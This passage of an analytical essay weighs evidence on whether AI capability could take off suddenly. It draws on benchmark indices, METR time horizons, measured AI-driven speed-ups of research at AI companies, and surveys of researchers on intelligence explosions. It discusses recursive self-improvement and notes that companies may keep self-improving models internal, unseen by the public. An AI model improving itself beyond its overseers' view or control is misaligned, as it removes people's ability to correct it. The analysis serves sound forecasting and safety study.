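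The loss omits a lot, however. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on GPT-4 by this measure after almost three years, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from work after pretraining. He also reports a suspicion that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

### A steady index

A jump on one task may not matter much, so it helps to combine many tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its Capabilities Index does this with a technique from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. The index treats a model's expected score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, as

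score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The calculation finds the values that best fit all the known results, and *C* is the model's place on the index. Epoch needs some such method because, Epoch AI reports, models typically reach the top of a single benchmark within one to three years.

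Using data going back to 2021, Epoch AI calculated that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI later dated the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen in nearly a straight line, at 14 points a year.

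Individual steps have been small. OpenAI's o1 reached 142.7 in December 2024. From then until June 2026, no new record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, only two points behind.

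From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra, the record rose by about 40 points in three and a half years. The rise looks gradual and visible, as the slow-development argument predicts, but it came from a succession of models rather than one machine that kept learning. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models from three companies set new records, about one every seven or eight weeks. DeepSeek, a latecomer, released R1 in January 2025, and it scored 139.7, four points more than o1-preview, which was just over four months old. Neither the frequent records nor DeepSeek's quick progress would have been possible if each new system had needed years of raising.

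### How large a step counts as a jump

Call a gain a capability jump if it equals several years of earlier progress and arrives at once. To test for one, divide the gain by the earlier yearly rate:

years of progress = gain / earlier rate.

The best candidate for an abrupt jump since 2023 is o1-preview, one of two reasoning models that OpenAI released in September 2024. It scored 135.8, which is 5.8 points above the previous record of 130.0, held by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. How many years that gain represents depends on the rate of improvement one chooses.

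| Rate for comparison | Points per year | Progress represented by 5.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3 | 23 months |
| Epoch's trend before April 2024 | 8 | 9 months |
| Epoch's trend since September 2024 | 14 | 5 months |

o1-preview's gain equaled almost two years of progress at the rate of the previous fifteen months, but compared with the rate that followed, it was an ordinary step that came a little early. The later rate is a doubtful standard because that trend begins with the reasoning models themselves. The lowest rate is also doubtful because GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from 121 to 130, so the true rate after its release may have been close to zero or more than 7 points a year.

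The case for a jump is stronger if we include the full version of o1, which followed in December. Six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 12.7 points higher, a gain that would take more than four years at the lowest rate and about nineteen months at Epoch's earlier trend. Models without the new training also improved by about five points over those months. Reasoning models therefore came close to a capability jump, but the gain took half a year and two releases. It came from a change of method, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and didn't require a longer period of childlike learning.

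### Single benchmarks leap

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system can learn by acting. The system plays small games it has never seen, without instructions. People can solve all of these games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best leading model scored 0.50% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

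Over the same six months, the record on Epoch's index rose from 158.6 to 166, almost exactly the usual pace. The index's formula shows how both can be true. Epoch AI notes that where a benchmark's curve is steep, a little extra capability makes a large difference to the score. For example, two benchmarks could both have a difficulty of 165, but one could be steep, with *a* = 0.5, and the other shallow, with *a* = 0.1.

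| Model | Index | Expected score, steep benchmark | Expected score, shallow benchmark | Actual ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 0.7% | 27% | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 15% | 42% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 62% | 52% | 62.7% |

The problems in ARC-AGI-3 seem to require a similar level of skill, so models tend to fail nearly all of them until they reach that level and then solve most of them soon afterwards. Scores on a benchmark with a wide mix of easy and hard problems rise slowly over many generations of models. An index that combines dozens of benchmarks rises steadily because at any time models have solved nearly all of some benchmarks, are improving quickly on others, and have hardly begun to make progress on the rest.

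Astra's score also rose without extra training, from 62.7% to 99.9% on the same day, when it ran in a different harness that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. A member of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, said that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The software company MindStudio objects that OpenAI's chart compared the 99.9% with the scores of older models tested under less favourable conditions. The 62.7% is therefore the fairer measure of progress between models, though the 99.9% better shows what Astra can do.

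A steady index is therefore weaker evidence against a sudden takeoff than it looks. An intelligence explosion requires machines to become good at AI research, not at everything, and nobody knows whether that ability will improve gradually or abruptly. If it improves abruptly, machines could go from poor researchers to excellent ones in six months while the index kept climbing at 14 points a year.

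### Longer tasks, and messier ones

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. Its staff first find out how long each task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they then fit a curve to a model's successes and failures to find its time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

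METR (2026) estimated in January that the length of tasks AI models can do had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At the faster rate, models would progress from one-hour tasks to forty-hour tasks, a full working week, in about sixteen months. A person needs many years to make the same progress. The index's rise of 14 points a year is consistent with this rate, with each 3.4 points corresponding to a doubling in task length.

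Measurements have become least reliable for the newest models, where a sudden change would first appear. METR has few tasks left that these models fail, and it warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. Small choices in the analysis now have a large effect on the estimates. In March, METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. If a model's horizon jumped from 20 hours to 200, METR could not measure the change clearly with its current tasks.

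Horizons also vary by type of task. Those for mathematics are similar to those for software, but METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. This unevenness fits the idea that quick, automatic feedback speeds up learning and the physical world slows it down.

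AI may also be further behind at office work than the benchmarks suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the models handle much shorter tasks in real use. At OpenAI, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Naam blames the choice of tasks, because benchmarks need problems that a program can mark right or wrong, and most work isn't like that. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

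Naam had little data of this kind from Anthropic, which publishes less of it, and Epoch is one small research institute. Still, these findings make it hard to claim that a machine with general, human-level ability existed by late 2026. A takeoff in Bostrom's sense, which starts from that level, would then still lie ahead.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The process that might cause a sudden takeoff could have started already. Anthropic tracks how much of its own AI research its model Claude "leads", under human supervision, in what it calls an R&D Automation Index. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The index doesn't measure how much faster the work went. In its public risk report that August, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast,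 Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version, where it allowed that the true figure might exceed two. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, again found no sustained doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Anthropic then let a small outside team from METR spend eleven weeks examining test results of released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewing about fifteen employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's central finding that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR measured this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Faster growth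 in computing power did not explain the speedup. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how close Anthropic was to Bostrom's crossover, the point where most of the inputs to further growth come from the AI itself. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI would account for 0.72 / 1.9, or about 38% of all current progress. Across METR's confidence interval, the share ranges from 27% to 51%. Human researchers were still directing the work, and by this estimate Anthropic had probably not reached the crossover, although it was no longer far away.

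The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

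The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024. When the index sped up in 2024, nearly all of the acceleration came from OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Since each company sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, with its AI assistants contributing little.

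The two explanations predict much the same progress at first but different progress later. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year and its rate has just doubled. If the rate doubles only once, the company gains 20 points in each of the next three years, or 60 in all. If better models keep speeding up the research so that the rate doubles every year, it gains 20, then 40, then 80, or 140 in all. Both give 20 points in the first year, and Anthropic's acceleration was only about a year old when METR measured it. METR's belief that AI's contribution was growing favours the feedback explanation, but it rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't examine.

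Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. People often overestimate such gains, and the newest model had not been in use for the whole year. But if the figures were right, the situation would resemble the earlier example in which researchers think faster but wait just as long for their experiments. Making just over half of the work twelve times faster, and the rest no faster, at most doubles the overall speed. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement too.

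The limit described by the pace premise might therefore slow a takeoff even though it doesn't slow pretraining. A large experiment in AI research can take weeks of computing, and researchers may need its result before they can design the next one. The size of the delay depends on how many such experiments an improvement requires, and a more capable machine might need fewer. The gradual progress so far doesn't show how many it would need, because people did most of the research behind that progress.

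A takeoff also might not happen in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has released its first model that meets its own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But much of the evidence for acceleration at Anthropic comes from models it had not released. Someone who looked only at public models, thezvi notes, could argue that progress had stepped up once in 2026 and otherwise continued at its old pace.

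## What researchers believe about slow learning and sudden progress

Test results can't show what will happen once machines do most AI research, so people have also asked AI researchers what they expect. Their answers are weaker evidence than a measurement. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, point out that expertise in AI research may not bring any special skill in forecasting. But the researchers can at least say whether they think slow learning is a good reason to expect a slow takeoff.

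### Kruel's interviews

From 2011 to 2013, Alexander Kruel, a member of the online forum LessWrong, emailed researchers questions about AI and published their replies. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the questions. Kruel asked the researchers to imagine an AI with roughly the abilities of a human professional in general reasoning, including science and programming, and to say how likely it was to modify itself until it was vastly superhuman "within a matter of hours/days/< 5 years".

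Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, thought the probability was essentially zero because the machine would need a lengthy period of development. He referred Kruel to the engineering society IEEE's technical committee on autonomous mental development. Weng had been its first chair, according to Michigan State University's *Juyang Weng*. Franklin thus drew the conclusion that Weng and colleagues had not. But the machine in Kruel's question had already reached a professional level, so it would already have completed any such period it needed. Franklin gave no reason why each improvement should require another.

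Michael Littman, who studies reinforcement learning, also put the chance of such a rise within hours at essentially zero. He doubted that a machine could greatly increase its intelligence by introspection, because intelligence involves trying things in the world and seeing what works. A model of the world can suggest solutions, but they still have to be tested in the world. This is a good objection if the machine only thinks about itself, but it is less convincing if the machine rewrites its own learning program, because it can test the new version on a computer.

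Others disagreed. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, thought rapid self-improvement by AI was likely within a few decades. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human developers to take a machine beyond human level first. He said the machine might then improve itself very quickly or might not be able to improve itself at all.

An average of the answers in these interviews would be unreliable. Kruel chose whom to write to, and his subject line mentioned "possible risks from artificial intelligence", which may have put off people who found the idea silly. He also asked about hours, days and five years in one question, so it isn't always clear which period an answer refers to.

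### Surveys of thousands

AI Impacts has run a much larger survey four times since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Many questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each participant also answered one of three questions about what would happen after that.

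| What might follow high-level machine intelligence | Median answer in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI doing nearly all research makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years | "About even chance" (41–60%) |
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% within two years, 80% within thirty |
| AI becomes vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% within two years, 60% within thirty |

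Of the 299 people who answered the first question, 29% thought the argument was likely to be right and 47% thought it was unlikely to be. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant didn't expect an intelligence explosion but considered it a substantial possibility.

AI Impacts didn't ask about a takeoff lasting days to months. But the chance of superintelligence within six months can't be higher than the chance within two years, so the median for a takeoff that sudden should be no more than 10%. The definition also sets a late starting point. By the time a machine beats people at every task, including the ones hardest for it, it will probably be far ahead of them at many others, so much of what Bostrom would call the takeoff might already have happened.

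These opinions have hardly changed. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that 54% of respondents gave the explosion argument a chance of more than 40%, compared with 51% in 2016. Yet researchers expected high-level machine intelligence by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 a year later. In the latest edition, from December 2024, they expected it by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Up to 2023, then, the progress of language models led researchers to expect human-level machines sooner, but not a faster takeoff.

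The wording of a question can matter more than any of these changes. In 2023 researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but they gave the same odds for machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. The answer format also matters, since people asked to name a year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The "about even chance" of an intelligence explosion could probably also change a lot if AI Impacts rephrased the question.

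Of the researchers invited, 15% responded in 2023 and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that these low response rates did little to distort the answers on human extinction, because the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else. This is reassuring about the extinction answers, but the comparison didn't cover takeoff speed.

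The choice of venues also leaves people out. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts doesn't invite researchers who publish at the main AI ethics conferences. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less. If company researchers are more likely to expect an intelligence explosion, the survey understates how common that view is.

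Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to respond. In the AI Futures Project's open survey, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, volunteers forecasting online gave a median of 2030 for human-level AI, twelve years earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey. Part of the gap comes from the AI Futures Project's definition of human-level AI, which covered only cognitive tasks. But the volunteers had been about right on benchmark scores in 2025, so their forecasts can't be dismissed as mere enthusiasm.

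The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts, so it can check their forecasts. Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports their predictions for a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Experts can therefore underestimate progress by years, at least on a single benchmark.

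The institute also described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, and at first reported that the average expert gave it a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the institute had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario as the best description of 2030. An expert who was certain of moderate progress, but expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", would answer 23%, and so would an expert who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose it. The institute corrected its report.

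### Those closest to the developmental view

Weng still holds all four premises. Since 2020 he has promoted "conscious learning", in which a network learns vision, hearing, language and planning during one continuous life. Michigan State University, where he used to teach, lists his talks and papers on conscious learning up to 2022, and none of their titles mentions takeoff.

The same list includes several complaints about deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Weng's main complaint is "post-selection", in which developers train many networks with different random starting points or settings, then report only the one that did best. He argues that they should publish the average error of all the networks they trained. To show how misleading selection can be, he describes a program that only stores examples but can reach zero error on any test, provided its author has the test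 and enough time and memory.

The size of the problem depends on how many questions the test has. Suppose a company trains 100 networks that would all get 80% right in the long run, and reports the best score on 1,000 questions. Chance alone would raise that score to about 83%. With 10,000 questions, it would be about 81%. This difference matters when rivals are one point apart, but it's too small to make a useless network look good. If some of the networks really are better, it's sensible to choose one of them, and the company only has to test it again on new questions.

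Benjamin Recht and colleagues had done much the same for image recognition in 2019, before Weng made his charge. They collected new pictures for two standard tests by following the original methods. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the larger test, but networks that had done better on the old pictures generally did better on the new ones. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures rather than years of tuning to the same test. Weng is right that developers should disclose how many networks they tried. But Weng's word "misconduct" doesn't fit a selection that developers describe openly, and inflated scores wouldn't explain why models now do well on games they have never seen.

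Mark Lee, a roboticist at Aberystwyth University, defends the learning, order and interaction premises. In his profile for The Conversation, he contrasts robots that learn like infants with the "Big Data and Deep Learning methods" of modern AI. Johnston (2023) explains in *The Construction of Reality in an AI* how Lee orders a robot's lessons. The robot acts under a constraint, such as making only large limb movements, until it stops learning anything new. The program then lifts the constraint, and the robot moves to the next level.

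In his book *How to Grow a Robot* (2020), Lee describes using this approach to take an iCub from the helplessness of a newborn to abilities like those of a nine-month-old, mainly reaching for objects and handling them. Lee and his co-workers had recommended the method in 2014 partly because it was fast, which makes it harder to use his robots as evidence for the pace premise. He favors growing robots because he thinks they would understand people better, and that reason doesn't depend on how quickly AI improves.

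Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who helped to build the curious robot on the play mat, has started using language models in his research. He and his colleagues argue that a machine should set its own goals and absorb the language and culture around it, as children do. In 2023 his group took a language model that had already learned from text and let it practise in a simulated world, where it received descriptions of rooms and objects and chose what to do. Oudeyer therefore still thinks a learner has to act. But his model gets much of its knowledge from text and practises at computer speed, so this research does not support the pace premise.

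The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik sees language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that lets people use what others have learned. In a 2025 article in *Science*, she and three co-authors called it a fundamental mistake to discuss such models as intelligent agents that might become superintelligent. Her version of the interaction premise is narrower than Weng's. She accepts that a machine can learn existing human knowledge from recordings, but thinks that discovering something new requires exploring the way children do.

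In one experiment by Gopnik's group, people had to draw a circle without a compass. Children often saw that they could trace the round base of a teapot, while several language models tended to pick the ruler, which is associated with compasses but doesn't help draw a circle. The group published this in 2023, and models have since become much better at exploring unfamiliar games. Gopnik's view implies that language models alone won't produce a takeoff, because they imitate. But she doesn't argue that a machine able to explore would have to explore slowly.

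Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known advocate of learning from sight. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and receives about 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerves:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes.

A large language model of the time was trained on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child had taken in about fifty times as much data. LeCun concluded that machines can't reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.

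The calculation counts bytes rather than useful information, and most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what it saw a moment before. Blind children also learn to talk and reason without any of this data. Even if LeCun is right about sight, people can record visual data. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, over sixty times what a four-year-old has seen. After further training on only about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for a robot arm. LeCun's own research thus undermines most of the interaction premise and, with it, the pace premise.

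But he does expect slow progress. He has said that human-level AI won't arrive in a single event, because researchers first have to work out how machines can understand the physical world, remember and plan. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he also considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. His forecast depends on how long people take to do this research, so it could change if machines did the work instead.

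David Silver, who led work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton come closest to the slow-development argument. Johnston quotes Sutton's 1999 prediction that reinforcement learning would focus for decades on machines that build their own representations of the world. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that learning from human data is reaching its limits. They want agents that learn from long streams of experience and receive rewards from the world, such as a health assistant that tracks a person's sleep for months.

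Silver and Sutton accept the learning and interaction premises, but they accept the pace premise only for physical experience. They expect agents of this kind to go well beyond human abilities. Their example of how fast this can happen is a program for mathematical proofs, which started with about 100,000 proofs by people and then produced 100 million of its own. But they also write that physical experience takes time. A new drug still needs trials, however clever its designer, and they say such delays may slow an AI's self-improvement. That claim is more defensible than Franklin's, but it still allows an AI to improve quickly at work done inside a computer, perhaps including AI research.

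### Researchers who expect an acceleration

Many of the people who build frontier models think AI research is this faster kind of work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Those working at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

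Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, in which models first become very good at programming, a large part of AI research, and then take over more of the rest. One company researcher said that an important threshold is whether a model can evaluate its own answers, after which human time would no longer limit progress. This responds directly to the slow-development argument, because a model that can check its own work doesn't have to wait for a teacher.

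Participants also saw other limits, with eleven mentioning computing power and five mentioning data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder. A doctoral student argued that nobody, not even experts with decades of experience, can reliably tell in advance which idea will transform the field. If researchers learn to judge ideas only by seeing which projects succeed over many years, machines may have to wait for some of the same results. The pace premise could then matter even for work done on computers.

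The interviews are better evidence of why researchers hold their views than of how many hold them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. Company researchers see unreleased models and have watched earlier objections fail, but their opinions, like those of academics, may partly reflect what is acceptable at work. Sceptical participants noted that companies have an incentive to exaggerate to investors, and academics said that colleagues might regard anyone who discussed an intelligence explosion as a crank.

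A poll from October 2026 suggests researchers still disagree widely. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online. About 26% said AI can already help create better versions of itself with little human involvement, and another 21% expected this within two years. But 52% thought general intelligence still requires a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and an AI that helps build its successor may still do so slowly.

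The company researchers' view also casts doubt on the claim that people would be able to watch a machine grow up. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. They said that releasing a model helps competitors and takes up computing power that the company could use for its own research.
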